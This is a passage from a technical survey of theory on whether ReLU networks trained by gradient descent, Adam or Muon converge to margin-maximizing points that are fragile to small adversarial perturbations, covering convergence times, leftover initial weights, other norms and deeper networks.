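The successful runs continued until the two margins differed by at most 0.001, which usually took up to a few hundred thousand steps. The example above would take about 300,000. By then, the numerator of the threshold $x^* = (b_2-b_1)/(w_1-w_2)$ is close to its final value, and $x^*$ changes mainly because the denominator is slowly growing. In about 10% of successful runs, the numerator approaches a value of at least 1. Reducing the error to 0.01 in those runs requires a denominator of about 100, which takes on the order of $10^{43}$ steps to reach.

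Smorodinsky and colleagues call the convergence prohibitively slow and consider it highly improbable that larger networks converge faster, but they have no proof for larger networks. The slow rate also matters little here, since the radius in the example never falls below 0.79. The theorems on fragility concern losses of robustness that grow with the number of examples or clusters, and a constant factor of this size would not affect them.

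Larger steps can avoid this logarithmically slow convergence, because the margins depend on the sum of all the step sizes. If the loss falls roughly like one over that sum, reaching a loss of $10^{-30}$ takes about 80,000 iterations with the growing step size that Vardi and colleagues used in their experiments, and about $10^{35}$ with a fixed step size of $10^{-5}$. For linear classifiers, earlier work proved that increasing the step size as the loss falls makes the margin converge faster, at a rate of $1/t$. Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that in ReLU networks such large steps can overshoot and switch neurons off permanently.

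### When does a network with a fragile limit become fragile?

The fragility theorems imply that, from some finite time on, a single perturbation flips the sign of the output on every training point. At the limit, this perturbation takes the output on a positive example from $+1$ to $-1$ or below. The output depends continuously on the weights, so the sign still flips once the direction of the weights is close enough to its limit. The direction converges, so this happens in finite time. The theorems don't bound this time, and it can be enormous.

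A network can stay robust for as long as anyone could train it and still converge to a fragile limit. One example has 3,332 orthogonal inputs in 10,000 dimensions, half from each class. Gradient flow starts at the explicit robust network with one neuron per example, with all its parameters multiplied by 7. This scaling leaves the robust radius of at least 50 unchanged and raises every margin to 49. The exponential loss is then about $5\times10^{-22}$, far below $1/n$, so both the convergence theorem and the fragility theorem apply. In the limit, a perturbation of length 8.7 flips the classification of every training point. But the gradients are so small that after $10^{18}$ units of time no weight vector has moved by a thousandth of its length.

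This start is artificial because choosing it requires knowing the robust network. A network that starts from very small random weights can become fragile early in training, as *Feature Averaging* proves for a finite number of steps. Stopping early can therefore leave a network more robust than its limit, as in the example with 3,332 inputs, or less robust, as in the example with two neurons. The two-neuron network was most robust before training and lost robustness in the first few hundred steps.

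Finite training also changes which points lie on the margin. Suppose the margins of two examples differ by 2 and keep that difference as they grow. At a loss of $10^{-3}$, a typical margin is about 7, so the difference is 29% of the margin. At a loss of $10^{-30}$, a typical margin is about 69, and the difference is only 3%. This is why the experiments of Vardi and colleagues had to reach such a small loss. Lyu and Li define approximate KKT points, which satisfy the equations up to small errors, but the fragility theorems are stated only for exact KKT points.

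### Fragility from leftover initial weights

At an exact KKT point, every hidden weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs. If the inputs lie in a subspace, the weight vectors lie in it too, and moving an input perpendicular to the subspace does not change the network's output. The universal perturbation of Melamed and colleagues consists of the parts of the initial weights perpendicular to that subspace, so it exists only in networks that have not reached an exact KKT point.

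The leftover weights give the output a slope. With standard starting weights, if $k_a$ of the $h$ neurons are active at an input and the data leave $\ell$ of the $d$ dimensions unused, Melamed and colleagues show that the slope perpendicular to the data is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k_a\,\ell}{2hd}}$$

with high probability. If half the neurons are active and half the dimensions are unused, this is about 0.35. The slope does not grow with training, but the output does. The perturbation therefore has to grow with the output, roughly like $\ln t$. Longer training thus makes this attack harder, though extremely slowly. At a loss of $10^{-6}$ the output is only about 14. For inputs of norm 100, it would have to grow to the order of 100 before the perturbation became comparable to the input, and a margin of 100 means a loss of about $10^{-44}$.

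Two changes to training make the perpendicular slope small much sooner. The first is to start with smaller weights, with a standard deviation of order $1/d$ instead of the usual $1/\sqrt d$. The slope is then at most $1/\sqrt d$, which corresponds to perturbations of order $\sqrt d$. The second is to add a penalty of $\frac\lambda2$ times the squared norm of the weights to the loss, which shrinks the leftover part by the factor $1-\eta\lambda$ in every step. With $\eta\lambda=0.0001$ and $d=10{,}000$, about 50,000 steps bring the slope down to $1/\sqrt d$. But the penalty also stops the weights from growing forever, so the theorem on convergence to KKT points no longer applies directly.

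Neither change addresses the averaging of examples or clusters, which happens within the span of the data. Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights in three-layer networks, using random points in 28 of 784 dimensions and MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. Shrinking the first layer's starting weights made the networks more robust to unrestricted attacks and to attacks perpendicular to the data, but attacks within the data's subspace worked almost as well as before.

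### Other optimizers

The proofs of fragility rely on KKT equations for the Euclidean norm of the weights, but other training methods lead to other norms. In *Flavors of Margin*, Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024) studied steepest descent, which changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a given step length. Measuring this length in the Euclidean norm gives gradient descent, while measuring it by the largest change in any single weight gives sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount. They showed that with infinitely small steps and a small enough loss, every limit direction is a KKT point of the margin problem for the chosen norm, including for ReLU networks.

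*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends this to two widely used methods. Adam approaches KKT points of the problem of minimizing the largest absolute weight (the $\ell_\infty$ norm). Muon, which treats each weight matrix as a unit, approaches KKT points of a problem based on the matrices' largest singular values. The proofs assume that the step size decays, that the direction of the weights converges with a positive margin, and that the network is smooth in its weights, which excludes the ReLU.

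For ReLU networks, the conclusions still hold if every neuron eventually stops switching on or off on each training example. This appeared not to happen in the ReLU experiments on MNIST. Even so, each method reached or nearly reached the largest margin in its own norm, with both ReLU and squared ReLU.

Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the KKT equations only require that wherever a weighted sum of the inputs has a nonzero coordinate, the neuron's weight has the same sign and the largest absolute value in the network. The weight vector no longer has to equal that sum, so it can lie outside the span of the data, and the argument about the direction $u=\sum_iy_ix_i$ fails.

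Networks that minimize the largest weight may still be fragile. Suppose the $d$ inputs are $\sqrt d\,e_i$, along the coordinate axes, with half from each class, and the network has an even number $h$ of neurons without biases. If no weight exceeds $M$, each neuron adds at most $M^2\sqrt d$ to the output on an example. The smallest possible $M$ requires equal numbers of positive and negative neurons, each with weight $M$ on the coordinate of every example in its own class. Every optimal network therefore averages over whole classes, and a perturbation of length 2 is enough to bring its output on any example to zero or change its sign. By comparison, the best possible robustness radius for $d=10{,}000$ is 70.7. This argument covers only optimal networks and data aligned with the axes. Other orthogonal data could behave differently, because the $\ell_\infty$ norm changes when the axes rotate.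 Gronich and Vardi list the consequences for adversarial robustness as an open question.

For Adam, the infinite-time limit also depends on a tiny constant that the usual implementation adds to avoid division by zero. Earlier work studied a version of Adam with this constant but without momentum, and found that it leads to the same Euclidean margin problem as gradient descent, because the constant dominates once the gradients are small enough. The fragility theorems would then apply to the limit. Gronich and Vardi leave the constant out and argue that it is negligible for most practical training.

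### Deeper networks

Convergence to KKT points holds at any depth for ReLU networks without biases or skip connections. Biases in deeper networks usually break the scaling property that the proof needs. Frei and colleagues cite 2022 work by Kunin and colleagues that extends the margin result to a broader class of networks.

The fragility proofs cover only two-layer networks. In a deeper network, the first layer's weight vectors at a KKT point are still weighted sums of training inputs, so off-subspace fragility again disappears in the limit. The difficulty in extending the proofs comes from the signs of the coefficients in these sums. In a two-layer network, a neuron's output weight determines whether the neuron raises or lowers the output, and this is the same for every input. In a deeper network, later layers can make the same neuron raise the output on one example and lower it on another.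 The signs of the coefficients then need not follow the labels, and moving along $u$ need not push all the neurons in a harmful direction.

As of late 2026, there appears to be no theorem showing that every KKT point of a deeper ReLU network is fragile on nearly orthogonal or clustered data. The evidence that deeper networks are fragile comes from experiments. Min and Vidal trained a four-layer ReLU network on orthogonal clusters and found that it was not robust, and Melamed and colleagues observed off-subspace fragility in deeper networks too.
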